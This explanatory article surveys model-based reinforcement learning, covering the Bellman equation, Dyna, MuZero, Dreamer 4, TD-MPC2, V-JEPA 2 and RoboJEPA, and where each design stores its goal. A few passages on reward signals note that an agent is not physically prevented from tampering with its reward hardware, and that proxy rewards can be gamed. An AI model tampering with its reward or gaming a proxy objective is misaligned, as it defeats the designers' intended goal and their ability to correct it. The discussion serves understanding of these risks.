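# Model-based reinforcement learning as a path to general intelligence, and the safety of learned planners

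## What are the parts of a model-based reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions without being shown the right answer. After acting, the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a function that predicts what follows from a given situation and action. A planner uses those predictions to compare courses of action before the agent commits to one. A learned value function estimates how much reward will follow after the last step the planner considers.

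Model-based reinforcement learning is decades old, and systems such as MuZero and Dreamer have used it to play games and control simulated bodies. Some researchers expect the same design, scaled up, to lead to general intelligence. This is contested because the strongest general systems of late 2026 are language models with no separate planner. The design also matters for safety. When an agent's predictions, search and objective are separate, any of them can go wrong, and engineers can inspect or change them one at a time. The vocabulary for both debates comes largely from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

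### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the robot searches when the charge is low, the charge stays low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

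Numbers like β are transition probabilities. Together they make up a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ and reward r come next if the agent takes action a in state s. The states, actions, rewards and this function form a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical statement of a reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

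An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Real agents seldom see the full state of their environment. A household robot, for example, sees only one room through its camera. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) therefore defines the policy over the task and the whole history of observations and actions. If the agent sees the full state of a known environment, the policy needs only the current state and the task.

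The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward more than 22 steps away counts for less than a tenth of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Discounting also keeps such endless sums finite.

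All of this depends on a large assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives over time. They defend it on the practical grounds that the approach has worked widely, which does not prove it.

### Values and the Bellman equation

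Suppose a small world has two decision points, A and C. At A, going left gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to C, where the only move is an exit with a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better than going left even though it gives no immediate reward.

The 9 is a value: the return the agent can expect from that choice onwards. Values depend on how the agent will behave later, so the formal definition ties them to a policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and V(s) for the expected return from s under that policy. Then

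V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

where the second sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r. This is the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state is the average, over everything that could happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. It replaces a question about the entire future with a question about one step, provided the agent already has estimates for the neighbouring states. Nearly every method in the field, with a world model or without, works by pushing estimates towards agreement with some version of this equation.

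A grid example from the textbook shows how to calculate a square's value from those of its neighbours. An agent moves at random over twenty-five squares, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. The centre square's neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Moves from the centre earn no immediate reward, so its value is 0.9 times that average, or 0.675, which matches the listed 0.7 after rounding. Two special squares show that a square's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. Leaving the first earns 10, but its value is only 8.8 because the agent is sent to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. Leaving the second earns 5, and its value is 5.3 because the agent is sent to a square with a positive value.

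### Four things that people call "the reward"

Much of the argument about the safety of these agents turns on which of four quantities somebody has in mind.

The reward function is the rule that the designers set. In the small world, it assigns 10 to the exit from C. The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives. The two usually agree, but if a faulty sensor turns every 10 into a 7, the agent receives 7 even though the reward function still assigns 10. The reward model is the agent's learned prediction of the signal, so after enough trips it will predict 7, and the agent can't tell from its experience that this is a mistake. The value function is the learned estimate of total future reward. It can be high for a step that gives no immediate reward, such as going right at A.

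Sutton and Barto use "reward signal" for both the rule for computing reward and the number the agent receives, which is harmless in a textbook where the two always match. They also treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it is inside the robot's body, because this computation defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Drawing the line between agent and environment this way simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't physically prevent an agent from tampering with the hardware.

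The textbook advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns reward for capturing pieces may find ways to capture pieces but lose the game. It recommends putting hints about how to win in the initial policy or value function instead.

### Learning with and without a world model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function straight from experience. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

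Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The "max" picks the best action a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how much of the correction to apply. The term in brackets is a prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected. It differs from reward, since a reward of 10 that the agent fully expected gives an error of zero.

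Brains seem to carry a similar error signal. Sutton and Barto describe recordings that the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues made from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Early in training, many of the neurons fired when a drop of juice arrived. Later they fired when a light signaled that juice was coming, and no longer when the juice arrived. When expected juice didn't come, their firing fell below its resting rate. The match is imperfect (the simplest version of the theory wrongly predicts a later dip when a reward comes early), but the firing tracks the error far better than it tracks the reward.

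After training, a model-free agent can act by looking up which action has the highest estimated value in its current state. These values don't record why an action is good. A model-based agent stores which state and reward follow from each action in a given state, and can use this to compute values when it needs them. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, classify methods by whether they have a model and whether they store a general answer, meaning a policy or value function that covers every situation. Pure planning uses a model to compute an answer only for the current situation, and typically discards it afterwards. Model-free learning stores a general answer but has no model. Model-based reinforcement learning, by their definition, has both.

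Their definition does not require the agent to have learned its model. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, counts as model-based although its programmers gave it the rules. For general agents, the most important case is one like a kitchen, where the agent isn't given the rules and must cope with errors in a model it built from limited data.

Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model, but they focus on the dynamics because predicting one extra number, the reward, is comparatively easy. That focus is sensible for engineering, but the reward function should be treated as a separate part when we ask what an agent will pursue.

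### Two uses of a world model

An agent can use its world model to plan when it chooses an action. The planner starts from the current state, uses the model to simulate various sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and picks the first action of the best sequence. Each simulated sequence is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the planner's horizon. Few planners can simulate every sequence to the end, so they use the value function to estimate the rewards beyond the horizon.

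With a perfect model, searching deeper usually gives better decisions, because they depend less on the agent's value estimates where the search stops. But deeper search also takes longer. Sutton and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that chose better moves when it searched further. It had only seconds for each move, so it could look just a few steps ahead along selected lines of play.

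The other way to use the model is for practice. The model generates simulated experience, and the agent learns from it with an ordinary learning rule, as if it were real. The agent does this planning before it has to make a decision, so it can respond at once. Richard Sutton's Dyna is the classic design of this kind. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described a single process that runs alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. A year later, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* set out the general scheme, in which the agent acts on what it perceives without stopping to plan.

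In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step and applies the Q-learning rule to the result. It then records the next state and reward for that state and action in a table, which is its world model. Then, n times, it picks a state and action it has tried before, looks up the outcome in the table and applies the Q-learning rule again. If n is zero, Dyna-Q is equivalent to plain Q-learning.

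Sutton and Barto tested this in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal, averaging over 30 runs. The first trip took about 1,700 steps regardless of the number of practice updates per real step, because the agents had not yet learned anything. With no practice updates, the agent needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. With five per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three. Without planning, each trip extends the known route back from the goal by only one square, whereas practice updates spread information about the reward back through most of the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start.

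The experiment favoured planning in two ways. The maze never changed and had no randomness, so every entry in the model was correct. Planning was also compared with a method that passes value back only one step at a time, and the textbook notes that passing it back several steps would have worked better. The maze does show that an agent with a correct model can learn far more from the same experience, though it needs more computation.

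### When the reward changes

In the earlier example with A and C, suppose an agent has learned that going right is worth 9 and that C is worth 10. The reward at the exit then drops from 10 to 2, while the reward for going left stays at 4.

Once its reward model includes the 2, a planner that looks two steps ahead computes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for going right, compares it with 4 for going left, and immediately goes left. It can work this out without visiting A again.

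A model-free learner chooses using only its stored estimates, and 9 is greater than 4, so it goes right. Suppose its learning rate is 0.5 and it updates its estimate for A when it arrives at C, before it takes the exit and updates its estimate for C.

| Trip to the right | Estimate for "right" at A, after the trip | Estimate for C, after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
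| 2 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 2.25 |

The first trip leaves A's estimate unchanged, because the learner updates A before it reaches the exit and finds the lower reward. The estimate falls below 4 only after five trips. From then on the learner goes left, and its estimate for going right stays at 3.15, well above the true 1.8, unless it explores that way again. Starting the learner at C and letting it take the exit many times would only partly help. C's estimate would settle at 2, but A's would stay at 9 until the learner set out from A again. Two such trips would lower it to 5.4 and then 3.6. A Dyna agent falls in between, because its table holds the new reward after one real trip and it can make the remaining corrections using simulated experience.

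Psychologists use the same logic to find out what an animal has learned. In an experiment by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto describe, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. Like the planner, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, even though pressing had never made them ill. Adams later found that rats that had made 500 rewarded presses, instead of 100, kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with nausea, as a learner with stored values would. The planning account of such experiments is widely accepted, though some psychologists dispute it.

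The planner's advantage depends on its model being updated when the environment changes. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps while the old route stays passable. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never found the shortcut because its model still contained a wall there, and more planning made it less likely to check. A variant that added a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut.

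The advantage also depends on the horizon. A planner at A that looked only one step ahead would get its value for C from the value function. If that value were still the old 10, the planner would compute 9 and go right, and the up-to-date reward model would go unused. A working agent's objective therefore lies partly in the reward model and partly in the value function, so changing only one may have a delayed effect on behaviour, or none.

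With that proviso, the objective is a replaceable part of the agent. Zhu writes the dynamics of an environment as one function and the reward for a task as another, so the same knowledge of kitchens can be used for any number of tasks in them. In the small world, when the reward at the exit drops from 10 to 2, the agent keeps everything it knows about getting from A to C, but its behaviour reverses because that one number has changed. The planner cannot check whether the number is the one its designers intended. It would also have turned left if a broken sensor had reported 2 while the actual reward was still 10.

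## How do current systems learn a world model and choose actions with it?

A model of a small world fits in a table with one row for each state and action. A Go board or a camera image has too many possible states for a table, so current systems use neural networks that compress each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers describing the situation, and predict how an action will change it. The systems differ in what they learn to predict and how they choose actions. MuZero predicts only rewards, values and promising moves, and searches a tree of possible futures before it acts. Dreamer predicts what the agent will see and trains a policy on those predictions. TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 predict future latent states and search for a good sequence of actions.

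### MuZero's tree search

AlphaZero used the rules of its games to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model. MuZero still gets a list of legal moves for the current position, but beyond that it relies on what it has learned. The work appeared in *Nature* in December 2020, when *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) presented it to a general audience.

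MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy (a probability for each action).

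To choose a move, MuZero runs a series of simulations that gradually build a tree. Each simulation starts from the latent state of the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried. At every state s on the way, it takes the action a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return the search has found so far from taking action a in state s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the probability the policy gave that action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

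Suppose the search has taken move A 15 times, with an average return of 0.6, and move B once, with a return of 0.5. The policy gave A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. A's score is then 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B's is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average return. If B's average stays at 0.5, the search goes back to A once it has tried B four times in total. The second term raises the scores of moves the search has rarely tried, especially those to which the policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

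When its search reaches an untried action, MuZero runs the dynamics function once to get a reward and a new latent state, then the prediction function once to get a value and policy for that state. It then works back up the path, updating each action's average Q with the sum of the discounted rewards that followed and the discounted value at the end. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it samples a move, favouring the ones it visited most.

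MuZero learns from records of its own games. It encodes the observations at one moment, runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that it really took, and compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large network weights

The sum covers the starting moment and each of the five steps. The reward target is the reward MuZero received. The value target in a board game is the final result. In Atari, it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The policy target is the share of visits the search gave each action. The policy therefore learns to predict the search's results, and as it improves, it guides later searches towards better moves.

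MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's level. The best earlier system, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

Search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when Schrittwieser and colleagues raised its search time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds, and it performed about as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. A fully trained agent played well even with a single simulation, when the policy alone picks the move. Search still mattered for learning. On Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained by Q-learning with no search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

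### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

MuZero's loss does not compare latent states with the board or the screen, so the network can drop any detail that never affects rewards, values or good moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this idea exactly. The definition replaces the value function on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with any function v. For a given policy, a model then gives each state a number, which is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give every state the same number for every policy and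 function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to state X half the time and to state Y the other half, with no immediate reward. X is worth 2 and Y is worth 8, so the action is worth 5 on average. If a third state, Z, is also worth 5, a model that predicts the action always leads to Z gets the next state wrong every time but still gives the correct value. If the task then changes so that Y is worth 0, while X and Z keep their values, the action's true value falls to 1, but the model still gives 5.

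A value-equivalent model therefore weakens the main benefit of separating knowledge from goals. In the earlier example with A and C, the agent could reverse its behaviour after one reward changed because its model of where actions lead was correct. An agent whose model is correct only for one task's values may not be able to adapt this way when the task changes.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the more policies and functions a model must support, the less it can differ from the true environment. In an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, the set of models that are value-equivalent for m linearly independent policies and k linearly independent functions has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. With ten states, four actions and four policies, five functions leave up to 200 dimensions in which a model can differ from the true one. Ten functions leave none, so only the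 true model remains. An agent with one narrow task can therefore use an inaccurate model, but a model that must support every policy and every value function has to be accurate.

In the same work, Grimm and colleagues also argue for accepting some distortion. A small network often cannot represent the true world, and it is usually trained to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible. They proved that this training can produce a model that gives wrong values even when the network could have represented one that gives the right values. For example, the network may use its capacity on frequent details that are irrelevant to the task. Whether a trained MuZero meets the definition is a separate empirical question, and the answer can depend on the policies used to test it.

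### Dreamer's practice on predicted experience

Dreamer's world model predicts what the agent will see as well as what reward it will get. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, in which an encoder compresses each input into a latent state. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next latent state from earlier ones and the agent's actions. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder rebuilds the original input from the latent state, and the loss includes errors in the rebuilt input. Training therefore pushes the latent state to keep information that MuZero could discard. The decoder also lets people watch a rollout as video.

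Dreamer 3 uses its world model for practice, as Dyna did. In this process, called imagination training, it starts from a situation in its stored experience and runs the world model and the policy forward for 16 steps. The predicted rewards train the value function, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to high returns. When Dreamer 3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the policy without looking ahead.

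Sixteen steps is short compared with the time the agent's goals can take. Dreamer 3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward just after the end of the rollout still counts for 95% of its full amount. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the rollout covers only about 5% of the total discounted return, and the value function has to estimate the rest.

Dreamer 3 used one configuration to beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including simulated robot control, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, and use each tool to reach the materials for the next.

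### Dreamer 4's three training phases

Dreamer 3 learned Minecraft by playing it, which is a poor option for a physical robot that can break things while it learns. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, with no access to the game during training.

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns to predict video. A network of 400 million parameters compresses the frames, and a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The transformer starts with random noise and cleans it up in four passes. A more standard design with 64 passes ran at 0.8 frames per second, which is far too slow for an agent that needs a lot of practice. Dreamer 4 runs at 21 frames per second on one H100 chip, slightly faster than the game.

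The world model needs few recordings with known actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. In a separate test, the model received actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes but still predicted their effects in two very different regions, with 76% and 80% of the benefit. This matters for scaling up because the internet has a great deal of video, but very little of it includes a record of the actions taken.

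In the second phase, the transformer receives an extra input specifying which of 20 tasks to do. It learns an initial policy by predicting the human player's next actions, and a reward model by predicting the task's reward. The part of the network that predicts video doesn't receive the task input, so the task can affect its predictions only through the actions. The video loss also uses an ordinary sample of the recordings, because a sample full of successes would make the predictions too optimistic.

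The third phase is imagination training. Dreamer 4 starts a rollout from a moment in the recordings and continues it with its own policy and world model. To judge the actions in a rollout, it works backwards from the end and computes a λ-return for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and v is the value function's estimate of all the reward that follows. At the end of the rollout, the λ-return equals v. At earlier steps, λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the return from the rest of the rollout gets relative to v. Take a rollout of two steps with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The second step earns 1, and the value function estimates that 4 more will follow, so the return from the second step is 5. The first step earns 0. The value function estimates that 3 will follow it, but the rollout gives 5, so the return from the first step is 4, the average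 of 3 and 5.

Dreamer 4 makes an action more likely if its λ-return is at least as high as the value function's estimate, and less likely otherwise. It ignores the size of the difference so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. This phase updates only the policy and the value function. The transformer stays frozen, which saves computation and prevents training in this phase from changing the model's predictions.

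Dreamer 4 also keeps a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase, which imitates the human players. The loss includes a penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the copy's. This penalty is meant to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable, and it also keeps the agent closer to situations that the recordings cover. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the risk that, in agents like Dreamer, errors build up over a rollout and the policy learns from outcomes that the model predicted wrongly.

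### How well Dreamer 4 plays Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent received images of the screen and used the mouse and keyboard. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

Dreamer 4 reached each Minecraft milestone up to the stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. No earlier agent had found diamonds in the game from recordings alone. An agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, which imitated the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's VPT, an older imitation agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further.

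The most informative comparison is with Dreamer 4 after the second phase, before imagination training, because both agents use the same world model and recordings. Imagination training raised the success rate and let the agent reach milestones sooner, with larger improvements for harder items. The comparison with VPT is harder to interpret because VPT couldn't take instructions, whereas Dreamer 4 received a prepared list of tasks leading step by step towards the diamond.

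Dreamer 4 learned to carry out each stage well, but people did much of the long-range planning when they wrote that list and worked out the order of the stages. At 20 actions per second and a discount factor of 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full amount, so the value function gives the agent almost no reason to chop wood now for a diamond in 20 minutes.

Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4's world model on its own by letting a person play inside it. The player had 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat, or looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of a rival model called Oasis, and none in another called Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model tended to fill in a large structure nobody had built. Dreamer 4's main weakness was memory. It works from the last 9.6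 seconds of video, about six times as much as the earlier models but very little for an hour-long game, and inventory items sometimes changed.

Standard Dreamer samples one latent state and follows it through a rollout. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, tracked several latent states at once so that the agent could prepare for incompatible futures, such as an opponent going left or right. On a simple simulated game of tag, scores rose by 4.5% and varied 28% less between episodes. This modest gain in a toy setting doesn't show whether the method would help a model of Dreamer 4's size.

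### TD-MPC2's search over movements

MuZero's tree has a branch for each possible move. A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so a tree can't have a branch for every movement. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) developed TD-MPC2 for simulated robots. Instead of building a tree, it starts with rough guesses at a whole sequence of movements and improves them.

Its world model is partway between MuZero's and Dreamer's. An encoder produces a latent state, and a dynamics function predicts the next one. The loss compares that prediction with the encoder's output for the next observation. The model is also trained to predict the reward and the value, but it has no decoder, so it never reconstructs an image. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to better control.

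The planner draws many sequences of H actions from a bell-shaped distribution. It runs each through the model and scores it as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴQ

where the r terms are predicted rewards and Q is the value function's estimate at the end of the sequence. It then shifts the distribution towards the sequences with high scores and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent performs one action, observes the result and plans again, using the previous plan as a starting point. A learned policy also suggests some of the candidate sequences, so the planner doesn't depend entirely on random guesses.

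Hansen and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout. It outperformed Dreamer 3 and a strong model-free method in each of the four groups of tasks. They then trained single agents of different sizes on 80 tasks, using 545 million recorded steps from agents that had each learned one task. The average score, out of 100, rose with the number of parameters:

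| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 70.6 |

Hansen and colleagues report that performance had not saturated at the largest model size, but the last increase in size used more than six times as many parameters to gain only 2.6 points. In another experiment, an agent trained on 70 tasks and then briefly on a new one did about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. They expect a truly general version to need several orders of magnitude more tasks than were available.

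### V-JEPA 2 and planning towards a picture

Unlike TD-MPC2, Meta's V-JEPA 2 does not need a reward for every task it learns. It follows the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal that a system should learn mostly by watching, and should predict in latent space so that it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the latent description of what was hidden.

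This teaches the network how scenes tend to change, but not what a robot's actions will do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video that had no labels for the task or for success. This second network predicts the latent state of the next frame from the current latent state and a movement of the arm. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

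To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a latent state. The planner samples movements, predicts where each will lead and measures the distance between the prediction and the goal:

cost = the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and goal latent states

The planner keeps the samples with the lowest cost, draws new ones around them and repeats. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again. The system has no reward model or value function, so the photograph and the measure of distance from it fully define the goal.

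Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on far more robot recordings to imitate human operators. Each success rate is the average across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
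| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC matched or beat Octo on every task. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a single trial changes a laboratory's success rate by ten percentage points. Placing an object also succeeded more often than grasping it, which is odd because every placement includes a grasp. Extra help in the placing tasks may partly explain this. The planner received three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule.

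The pictures were necessary because the planner looked only one movement ahead in the timed tests, and each movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres. Such a planner picks a movement that immediately makes the scene look more like the goal, but to put a cup on the other side of a table, the arm may first have to move away from where it appears in the final picture. Longer plans would handle this, but the model's errors grow with each predicted step, and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

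In the same experiments, predicting video made planning much slower. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, as the world model for the same kind of planner. On one graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, so one attempt to pick up and place an object would take over an hour. It reached the target point in 80% of trials but never completed a placement. V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many samples in 16 seconds, and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos might have done better with an equal number of samples, but four minutes per movement is already impractical for a robot.

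### The robot planners of October 2026

*RoboJEPA*, also from Meta, is the direct successor to V-JEPA 2-AC. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The models had to predict the next frame and also many frames in a row from their own earlier predictions, which taught them to cope with their own errors.

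RoboJEPA plans towards a single picture of the final state, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2-AC needed. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, could solve tasks that required interacting with an object and making moves that didn't immediately bring the scene closer to the goal. On a real arm, success at grasping, lifting and placing also improved with model size. Smaller models often dropped the object by accidentally opening the gripper, whereas models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed.

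Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation C increases:

L(C) = A · C^(α − β ln C) + E

E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used, and A, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve correctly predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it. Across more than 50,000 test episodes, models with lower prediction error also planned better. Developers can therefore estimate how well a bigger model will plan before training it. Similar curves guided the growth of language models, and this is the first for world models trained on real data from many kinds of robot. However, it covers only one encoder and short manipulation tasks, and doesn't show that the trend will hold for open-ended work in a home or factory.

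Another way to improve this kind of planner is to give it better candidate actions. V-JEPA 2-AC begins with random movements, most of which are useless. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to predict the next latent state and to propose actions. The robot can carry out a proposal directly, or it can sample several, predict their results and choose the best. Compared with earlier planners of the same family, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks whose goal lay 100 steps away. Planning was also 32 times faster. Zhu uses the term "world-action models" for systems that learn to predict and to act together. The approach is similar to MuZero's, where a learned policy suggests moves and the search checks them. The results suggest that planners benefit greatly from narrowing the range of actions they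 consider.

### Where each design keeps its goal

The designs store the goal in different places, which affects how a person can change it. V-JEPA 2-AC takes its goal from a photograph, so supplying a new one redirects its next movement. A new reward model would also affect TD-MPC2's next plan, but the value function applied at the end of that plan would still reflect the old reward. Dreamer 4 can switch immediately between tasks it has practised, but a change to its reward model would not affect its actions until the policy had trained on it.

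| System | What the model predicts | When planning happens | Where the goal sits | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, values and promising moves | Before each action, by tree search | The predicted rewards and values, and the policy that guides the search | The moves searched, their visit counts and predicted values, but no picture of a latent state |
| Dreamer 4 | Video frames, and the reward for a task | During training only | The reward model and value function in training; the policy and the task input when acting | Rollouts as video, with predicted rewards and values, but no plan for the action it is about to take |
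| TD-MPC2 | Latent states, rewards and values | Before each action, over a short sequence of movements | The reward model and the value function | The candidate sequences and their scores, but no picture of a latent state |
| V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA | Latent states of future frames | Before each action, over one or more movements | A goal picture and a measure of distance from it | The goal picture, the planned movements and their predicted distance from the goal; for RoboJEPA, also rollouts as video |

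## Why do some researchers expect this design to lead to general intelligence?

MuZero, Dreamer and the robot planners each work in a narrow range of settings. Some researchers expect their design to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, largely because of arguments about what intelligence requires. Marcus Hutter defined a mathematically ideal agent that consists of a world model and a planner. Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that agents must learn from their own experience to go beyond what people know. Yann LeCun argues that agents must learn how the physical world works by watching it. Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain already uses a version of this design. All of them have to explain why language models, which have no separate planner, have become far more general than any system built this way.

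### Hutter's ideal agent

Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced AIXI in 2000 to define what an agent should do if it had unlimited computing power but didn't know what kind of environment it was in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the current step and m is the agent's last step. The final sum is the world model. It covers every computer program q that, given the agent's actions as input, would output exactly what the agent has observed so far, followed by one possible future. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward in that possible future.

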